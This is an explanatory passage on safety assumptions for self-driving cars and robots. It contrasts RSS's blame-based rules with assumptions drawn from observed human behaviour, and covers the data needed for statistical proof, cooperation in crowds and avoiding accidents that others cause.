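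Blame-based assumptions also need less data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of human driving, and think that society will demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. Showing this by driving alone would take about a billion hours, which is 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and the test would have to start again after a change to the software. They use these figures to argue against purely statistical safety claims, but the same difficulty applies to assumptions about rare behaviour, as with the household's 300 harmless draws. A legal rule can be set before any driving takes place, and investigators can check who broke it after a crash.

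The argument for basing assumptions on how people actually behave is that a crash can kill the passengers whoever is to blame. If the front driver brakes harder than the assumed limit, the rear car's proof no longer guarantees that it can stop in time. Someone deciding whether to ride in the car needs to know how often the assumption fails, which only observation can show. What people usually do can also justify giving a robot more freedom as well as less, as the freezing robot shows. No rule obliges a crowd to make way for a robot, but a robot that never expects it to may never get through.

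The two sides conflict most directly over cooperation. One of the five principles behind RSS is that right of way "is given, not taken". A robot that expects people to step aside may start moving before they have done so. They may then step aside only because it is coming, which makes its prediction come true but leaves them little choice. A robot that waits for each person to make room first avoids this but risks freezing. Moving slowly enough to stop if nobody steps aside would ease the conflict, because the robot's progress would then depend on cooperation but nobody's safety would.

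In other respects the positions are closer than they seem. The law may require a driver to allow for hard braking by the car ahead, but whether "hard" means 6 or 8 metres per second squared depends on brakes, roads and drivers. The IEEE 2846 phrase "reasonably foreseeable" likewise combines a prediction with a judgement about what is fair to expect, which can vary from place to place. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, notes that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts.

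RSS also requires a car to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another, even if someone else created the danger. If another driver runs a red light, the assumption has failed and the guarantee no longer holds. RSS still requires the car to brake, whereas a shield with a paradise state would let it accelerate.
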